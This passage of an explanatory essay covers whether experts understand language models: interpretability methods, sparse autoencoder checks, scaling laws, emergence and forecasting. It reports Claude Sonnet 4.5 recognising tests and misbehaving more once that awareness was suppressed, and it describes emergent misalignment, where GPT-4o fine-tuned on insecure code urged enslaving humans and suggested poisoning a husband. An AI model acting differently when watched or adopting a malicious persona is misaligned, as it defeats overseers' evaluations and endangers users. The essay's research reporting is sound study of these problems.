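The point about size is a good objection to a complete explanation that one person could hold in mind, but it is weaker against explanations of single behaviours. For example, the four steps of the circular method for addition replace a table of 12,769 answers. People also don't need to memorise everything they understand. Someone who knows how a database searches its records can look up a record when they need it. But looking things up doesn't help with rare cases, because nobody knows in advance which ones to look up.

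Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing each molecule. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress that activity. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the comparison.

Wiblin asked Nanda whether researchers were studying models at the wrong level. Nanda replied that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet knowledge of cells led to cancer treatments. Models also sometimes have a single direction that represents something quite abstract, whereas no atom corresponds to the economic forces in wartime Britain. Nanda doubts that anyone can tell in advance which level will be useful.

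### How much understanding is enough

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal is that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also wrote that he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a scan that would probably find tendencies such as lying or seeking power.

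Such a scan would not require researchers to explain every part of a model. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. He is optimistic because recent progress has been fast and because of an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to work out what it was. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He worries, however, that AI may advance faster than the tools.

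Hendrycks and Hiscott think the comparison with MRI supports their side, because a brain scan shows which areas are active but can't be used to trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Wiblin sums up the current view this way: that ambition is "probably dead", but partial understanding remains one of the best tools available. Wiblin pointed out that if researchers understood 90% of a model, any deception might be in the other 10%. Nanda agreed that interpretability alone can't rule this out, but said no other safety method can either. A tool that catches deceptive models fairly reliably is still very useful alongside other safeguards.

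Nanda's team gives several reasons for abandoning complete reverse-engineering. The errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the first part did. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use other software, which adds many steps to what they do.

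The team cites work by Lindsey's group at Anthropic as an example of what partial understanding can achieve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. The researchers had only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model, but they found a direction for this awareness by comparing the activations from just one pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind warns that in such experiments it is hard to tell whether behaviour changes because the model no longer suspects a test or because the intervention has a side effect.

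In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to several sceptical views, including the view that nobody can usefully explain complex networks. Potts argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on explaining. Guest and colleagues start from the same fact and conclude that people already understand networks, while Potts takes it as a reason to try. That fact doesn't show that the attempt will succeed, since a system can be fully open to inspection and still have no short description.

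Other sceptics say that interpretability hasn't improved any models. Potts's counterexamples include a 2013 method for seeing what an image network relies on, which helped its inventors design a leading classifier, and studies of how transformers represent word order, which led to better designs for handling long texts. Some sceptics cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple methods with more computing power beat methods built on human insight. Potts answers that just scaling up the older way of representing word order would not have been enough.

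Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, interpretability had no success story in safety, and that anyone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks would do best to rely mainly on people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. Potts would still invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. Sonnet 4.5 came fairly close to that situation, because the model recognised the tests and researchers had to intervene inside it.

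### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method that finds meaningful features in a trained model shouldn't find equally good ones in a model whose weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They made random versions of models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number while keeping the average and spread of each table of weights. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

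They then trained autoencoders on all the versions and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature. To score the description, they showed the model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the feature was active on those tokens. For the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance.

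A random network still receives text in which each word has its own vector, and its arithmetic can keep those vectors distinct. An autoencoder may therefore find a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday", and "responds to Tuesday" is an accurate description of it. However, the trained model's features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while the random models' features still responded to only one or a few.

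The study therefore shows that a high score for a feature's description is weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. It doesn't show that every such feature is an illusion. The scores distinguished trained networks from random ones better for the smaller Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess transformers than in random ones.

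In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of those features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which is what Hendrycks and Hiscott feared about compression.

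Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' own numbers at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on tests of editing a model's knowledge. One of the three versions was less random than this suggests, because its directions could turn up to 37° from where they started, which leaves room for a learned part three quarters as large as the random part. Even so, the result means that good scores on these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

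### A test of whether the features are useful

In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a more practical test. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a major advance, they should help with some task people already care about. The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

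The rival method was a linear probe. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight, adds the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Training sets the weights using examples that people have labelled. The team used 4,046 training examples and tested the methods on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the test examples were deliberately confusing, such as a request merely to repeat a harmful-looking text in capital letters.

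Probes that could use all the activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 together could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe that received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse, so the reconstruction probably lost some relevant information.

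The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders, although it didn't call them useless. Autoencoders had revealed, for instance, that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in a bracket. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results from simpler methods, even when looking for such flaws in the data. Nanda, who worked on both studies, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

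Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the DeepMind result as evidence against mechanistic interpretability. It is good evidence that autoencoders weren't the best detector, but a probe explains very little, since it can flag a request without showing how the model recognised it or what the model will do next. Smith and colleagues also point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly and the probe could be combining many concepts. They doubt whether a model has one true set of concepts.

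### A microprocessor as a test case

Nobody has a complete, correct explanation of a language model against which to check proposed explanations. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system that does have one, the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and then analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

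"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only some games. A researcher could mistake one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor", when it actually helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needed while starting up and another didn't.

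Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method that looks for patterns across all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of this revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on stored numbers and then repeats, which is what electrical engineering students learn about such a chip.

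The study is a warning about ablation in particular, because showing that a model fails without a certain part does not show what the part does. Nanda argues that neural network researchers have great advantages over neuroscientists, since they can see every number and repeat an experiment with a single change. But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the chip.

They themselves suggested that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers often do study a single operation, such as one kind of sum or one point of grammar. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) adds that trained networks make a better test than a microprocessor because they share more of the brain's properties. Not having a known answer to check against can even help, because researchers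 who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. They should instead design a new experiment to test what each explanation predicts, because untested explanations may turn out to be what Lindsay calls "enticing fictions".

### The several meanings of "mechanistic"

Another reason people disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability has succeeded is that they use "mechanistic" to mean different things. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings in use, and a stricter one that some researchers propose. A catalogue of what each neuron in a model responds to would count as mechanistic interpretability under some of these meanings but not others.

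| Meaning | What it covers | Does the catalogue count? |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | A complete causal path from input to output | No |
| Narrow technical | Causes found inside the network | No, unless experiments show effects |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that adopted the name | Only if its members wrote it |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI models | Yes |

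Even well-known causal results may not meet the strictest standard. An induction head is a part of the attention step that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B". It works with other parts to locate an earlier "A" and the "B" that followed it. Experiments support this account, so it is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. A complete path would also have to include how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to producing a new one.

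How broadly people define "mechanistic interpretability" affects the arguments on both sides. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. The successes Potts cites include informal studies of how networks behave, which are mechanistic only in the broadest sense. Google DeepMind's team presents the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an example for the field to follow, but doesn't consider it mechanistic interpretability because its main result was a practical fix rather than an understanding of the model.

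### What would count against each position

Amodei, Nanda, Hendrycks and Hiscott, and Potts set out these views in 2025, before researchers found that single neurons are easier to interpret than most in the field had thought. Those findings affect each position differently.

Potts's general optimism is the hardest to refute, because Potts treats the failure of current methods as a reason to look for better ones. Explanatory Optimism is also hard to refute, because a failed search for an understandable algorithm doesn't prove that there isn't one. On safety, Potts sets a more definite standard, which is that advanced interpretability must play a meaningful part in dealing with a real problem.

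Amodei's goal for 2027 is easier to check. Anthropic will have failed to meet it if teams that don't know what is wrong with a model keep missing most of its faults. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in specially trained models, which is progress towards the goal. But researchers know what they planted in those models. Nobody has a full list of the problems in an ordinary model, so a tool that finds most planted faults could still miss most natural ones.

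Google DeepMind says it would judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by whether they help with real tasks, rather than by how closely they approximate a model. The pragmatic view would be in doubt if such work regularly beat simpler methods. So far the results for neurons are mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though neurons don't need that training.

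Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field judged by its track record, and in 2025 they called its returns "roughly nonexistent". That now looks too harsh, though the Sonnet 4.5 experiment used a direction across many neurons, much as they recommend. Their argument about rare cases would fail if short explanations correctly predicted what a model does with unusual inputs that someone else chose.

The neuron findings don't yet pass that test. Tigges and colleagues, for example, measured the average loss, which rare cases barely affect. In a reply to that work, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it in use.

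## Predicting behaviour: what can be forecast and what surprises researchers

Understanding a system and being able to predict it are different abilities, and people can have either without the other. To anticipate harmful behaviour, researchers have to predict what a model will do. If they fail, that doesn't prove they don't understand the model, although it can look that way.

### Pendulums and tide tables

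A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. MathWorks' *Double Pendulum* explains that Newton's laws and the starting conditions completely determine its motion. Yet the motion can be chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose an error in the measured angle grows tenfold every two seconds. An error of 0.001° reaches 10° after eight seconds, which makes the forecast useless. Measuring the angle a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only six seconds.

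By contrast, people could predict tides long before they could explain them. High water at a port comes about 50 minutes later each day, in step with the moon, so anyone who keeps records can draw up a useful table. A thirteenth-century table from St Albans Abbey gives the time of high water at London Bridge for each day of the moon's cycle. Newton did not explain how the moon's gravity raises tides until 1687.

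Neuroscientists once estimated arm movements from brain activity with a simple formula that anyone in the field could follow. They can now use a neural network, which predicts accurately but is hard to interpret. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta concluded that science faces a trade-off between prediction and understanding. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that scientists can still learn about the brain from a model that is hard to understand, as long as they do the work of interpreting it.

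Guest and colleagues use cases like the pendulum to argue that all computational systems behave in ways people cannot predict, and that experts understand them anyway. They are right that unpredictability alone doesn't prove ignorance. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict what every program will do, including programs whose programmers understand every line.

An expert on pendulums knows more than the laws of motion. The German science centre phaeno has a chaotic pendulum with four moving parts, and its *Chaotic pendulum* explains that physicists can calculate the pendulum's small swings but not its large ones. So they know where their predictions will fail, and why. They also know that the pendulum will never swing higher than its energy allows, and that friction will eventually stop it. Similarly, a database expert may not know how long a search will take on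 a busy day, but does know that a correct search will return every matching record.

The pendulum is hard to predict because nobody can measure its angle perfectly. A language model's starting conditions are known exactly, since the prompt is a list of whole numbers and the weights are stored digits. But people have no shorter way to work out the model's output than running it.

### One answer or a kind of behaviour

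*Chaotic Neutrality*, from Open Book Publishers, includes a picture of a falling object covered in dots. Each dot follows its own tangled path, while the object as a whole falls smoothly. Someone could predict the fall without being able to predict where any dot will be.

The exact words of a language model's reply are hard to predict, partly because the program is usually set to pick each token by a weighted random draw. It can be easier to predict the kind of behaviour. Before seeing the reply, a person might correctly expect it to be in grammatical English, address the question, and not recommend poisoning anyone.

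This second task has more to do with understanding. Crook and Kästner say that people grasp something to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how to. By that standard, someone who fails to predict one reply may still understand the model, but failing to predict a whole kind of behaviour is stronger evidence that they don't. Success is weaker evidence than failure, since a regular user may know from experience what a chatbot tends to do without knowing why.

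### What scaling laws predict

Engineers can predict a language model's average error on next-token prediction very accurately before they train it. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs.

The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

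loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

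1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

or about 1.94 nats. This is the loss of a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.14. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the loss would fall only to 1.81, and training would take about a hundred times as much computing.

Those 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens belong to Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.99. From experiments on models of up to 16 billion parameters, the team predicted that a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text, would make better use of the same computing budget. The prediction was correct, even though Chinchilla was over four times as large as any model in those experiments. Chinchilla beat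 Gopher, and by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original team had rounded one exponent too heavily, and a setting had made its fitting program stop too early. The stated uncertainty was also far too small, since justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

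For Chinchilla itself, the corrected formula gives 1.97 instead of 1.94, so the mistake hardly matters there, but it matters much more for advice on how to train other models. The original constants imply that the best use of a Chinchilla-sized budget is about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had also found about 20 by two other methods, and used that ratio for Chinchilla.

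An earlier correction concerned how to divide extra computing power between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised engineers with ten times the computing power to make a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the difference to the fact that Kaplan's team used small models and left the embedding table out of the parameter count. That table holds a large share of a small model's parameters.

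Even the estimate of the lowest possible loss depends on which formula researchers choose. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 training runs on program code. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of 1.03% and implied that the loss can never fall below about 0.2. A rival formula had an average error of 0.82% and implied no lower limit of this kind. Scaling laws often extend a regular pattern very accurately, but researchers still argue about why the pattern holds.

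### Does the loss show which skills a model will have?

A forecast that a model's loss will be 1.94 nats doesn't tell us whether the model will be able to add. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite a case from 2022 in which loss fell smoothly as models grew, but accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. A straight line through the first two results would have given a badly wrong prediction of the third.

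In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. Their many examples include arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words.

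One of their examples shows how this can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

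Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that sudden jumps in models' abilities come mostly from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵, so steady gains in *p* can look like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count.

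| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The first and last columns change steadily, while the middle one seems to rise suddenly. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers will report a sudden new ability, and one who counts wrong tokens will report gradual improvement in the same models.

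Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 and related models to test whether abilities that seem to emerge suddenly do so because of how answers are scored. When they counted wrong tokens, arithmetic performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice is correct. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

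Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They found that the loss on several of these tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance, but noted that this didn't let anyone predict the model size at which accuracy would rise. The scoring rule also isn't always arbitrary. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Someone who needs the sum wants to know when the model will get every digit right. Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic can help predict that, but only if someone measures *p* in smaller models and correctly extrapolates it to larger ones.

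### Where the dispute over emergence stands

Research since then suggests that some jumps are real and others come from the scoring. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. As they increased the size of the model or the share of biographies, how well it learned the facts changed sharply at certain points. These sharp changes also appeared in the loss, which has no pass mark that could create them.

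Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work the same survey describes, found another cause of apparent jumps in ability. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some models succeeded and others failed, and the results formed two distinct groups even when scores gave partial credit. The share of successes rose smoothly with size. If that share rises from 20% to 80% between two sizes, someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a failure and then a success, which looks like a jump. Companies usually train their largest models only once, so they see only one of the possible results.

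Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of published models and found no sudden jump on any of twelve benchmarks. Their curves rose gradually and sometimes fell. But averages over models from many developers could hide jumps in individual models, so this result doesn't contradict Zhao's.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore seem to be right about many of the published cases, but changing the scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly recommends accepting a claim of emergence only if the jump persists under a different score and a different prompt, and doesn't come from mixing easy and hard questions.

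David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that researchers cannot tell from an accuracy curve whether an ability is emergent, and must find a simpler internal description that explains the behaviour. For example, anyone who knew the circular method used by the network that adds modulo 113 could have predicted the late jump in its accuracy. Researchers have not yet looked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

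In 2024, Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge told MIT Technology Review that nobody would know GPT-5's capabilities "until we train it and test it". Boaz Barak added that even in hindsight, it was hard to say why certain abilities had appeared when they did.

### The model that learned more than bad code

Researchers who are surprised by a model's new ability usually expected it to appear eventually and misjudged only the timing. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a behaviour that hardly anyone had expected at all.

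Researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying how well models can describe their own behaviour. They trained GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on a further 6,000 short exchanges. In each, a user asked for something simple, such as a function that copies a file, and the answer was code with a security flaw that neither the request nor the answer mentioned.

The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it also rated its code 15 out of 100 for security and its own alignment with human values 40 out of 100. The alignment score made the team curious. The model refused their request for a napalm recipe, but when they asked for three philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested muffins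 with antifreeze in them.

The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when the team asked it to answer in code. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

The researchers then varied the training data to find out what mattered, as Evans and the Decoder article *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* both describe.

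| Further training | Answers to harmless questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the flaws unmentioned | Often malicious |
| Secure code for the same requests | Normal |
| The same insecure code, but users ask for it for a class | Normal |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Rarely malicious |
| Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 | Malicious, if the question resembles the training format |

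The third row is the most informative because its answers contain the same code as those in the first row. What the model learned depended on why the assistant seemed to be writing that code.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find various experimental results. According to The Decoder, the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking beforehand was a good precaution, since many results seem obvious once people know them. But a surprise rating is less precise than a forecast, which would have required each researcher to say how likely the result was.

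Failing to predict this is harder to excuse than failing to predict a pendulum's swing, because it was a kind of behaviour regular enough for other teams to reproduce in other models. Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time by training models on bad medical or financial advice. Someone who understood how training changes a model should have been able to predict that training on insecure code would produce malicious answers, and that training on the same code would not if it was requested for a class. The researchers who ran the insecure-code experiment had every line of the data used in this further training, which weakens the reply, open to Guest and colleagues, that the surprise came from the data.

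### Explanations after the fact

Evans (2025) offered a first explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the discovery. An honest assistant would rarely hand over flawed code without a warning, but a malicious one might. Training that makes such answers more likely can therefore work by making the assistant more malicious.

A simplified calculation shows why mentioning the class made a difference. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is honest, and that a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as an honest one to give this kind of answer. Three examples multiply the odds of malice by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, which makes malice eight times as likely as honesty. If the user has asked for flawed code for a class, an honest assistant would provide it too, so the examples barely change the odds. Real training shifts the weights gradually, and Evans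 reports that the malicious answers also increased gradually.

Evans acknowledges that this leaves a gap, since the model could have learned to be malicious only when writing code. Evans answers that nothing in the training data rewarded it for staying honest elsewhere. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises later work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that broad misalignment is easier for the model to learn than narrow misalignment.

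In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after training on bad advice. They then tested the 1,000 features that had increased most by steering with each one, and found ten that strongly controlled the behaviour. The most effective represented a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

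They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each wrong answer and had no malicious text to imitate. A score carries very little information, so they suggest that the model already had a representation of a malicious character that training could easily activate. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models they trained. Further training on about 200 examples of good code removed the effect of the insecure code.

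Studies from 2026 support the idea that the misaligned persona exists in a model before further training brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model before its further training. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activations throughout that training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to a model that had not been trained further, the rate rose as high as 45.4%.

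In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to the kind of text models learn from. They searched a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Further training on those documents didn't reliably make models malicious, but training on questions and answers that the team generated from the same material did. So models may learn villainous characters from ordinary text, while something about the question-and-answer format makes the assistant adopt them.

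*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on researchers' subjective choices about what to manipulate inside a model. It instead examines whether the broad change is surprising at all, given how similarly the original model represents the examples involved. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models further trained only on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of the model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological ones, 4.5% did. Some studies have found similar rates after training on insecure code, so a few misaligned answers may not require malice in the data. Both rates are still far below the 40% found after training on bad advice.

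Predicting what a new set of training data will do is a stricter test of all these explanations. Wang and colleagues made a start by showing that the toxic persona feature could sometimes be used to detect misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers, but this still requires training the model first. At the end of the talk, Evans listed predicting such behaviour in advance as an open problem.

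### Forecasting the progress of AI

People also forecast how quickly the best AI systems will improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, worked with two other organisations to score 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
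| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although some forecasters answered after OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24%. The forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects outside such tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

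Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling even the higher figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The forecasters' record is weak evidence about whether anyone understands language models, because forecasting takes a different skill. The forecasters Epoch AI scored gave reasons such as past trends, how hard companies would work on a particular test, and whether those companies would want to publish a high score. None of these requires looking inside a model. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so even sharp disagreement about where AI is heading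 made little difference to the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

A correct forecast of progress is also little help in predicting what a given model will do. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so a score of 80.9% means the best model failed about 95 of them. Someone who had predicted that score exactly would still not have known which problems the model would fail, or what it would do to a user's files when it failed. Forecasters could not have predicted emergent misalignment by extending a trend, because nobody had measured it before Betley and colleagues found it by accident.

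## What experts have said in public, and why they contradict each other

In interviews and essays, experts say that people understand language models, or that nobody does, but they seldom say which part of a model they mean. Others then quote them out of context. Many of the contradictions disappear once it is clear what each expert was talking about, but a few are real.

### Fifteen statements from 2021 to 2026

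The claim that nobody understands neural networks is older than ChatGPT. In Fortune (2021), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "we don't understand how these neural networks work", which makes it hard to reason about their errors. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was more specific in Geneva in May 2024, when he said "We certainly have not solved interpretability", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of June 2025. Inquirer's 2024 headline, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, is much broader than his statement, which concerns only the mechanism.

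Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, give more examples in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They quote Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". They also say that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, acknowledged the lack of understanding in 2025, but they don't quote him, so it is unclear which kind of understanding he meant.

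In Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), American academics told their government that AI systems are black boxes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) distinguishes more carefully between the rules of training, which people design, and the behaviours that training produces.

Guest and colleagues, with their argument from design, and Eryk Salvaggio, who writes Cybernetic Forests, are on the other side. The investment firm SignalFire takes a middle position in *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), arguing that researchers completely understand the parts but not what a model learns. Another investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the boldest claim when it told President Biden in 2023 that the black box problem was over. Its partner Martin Casado told the US Senate the same in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023).

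The latest statements come from another *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios, from September 2026. It quotes Altman again, along with Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests methods of checking models for bad intentions.

| Who | When | Words | What they concern | Do they hold in that sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
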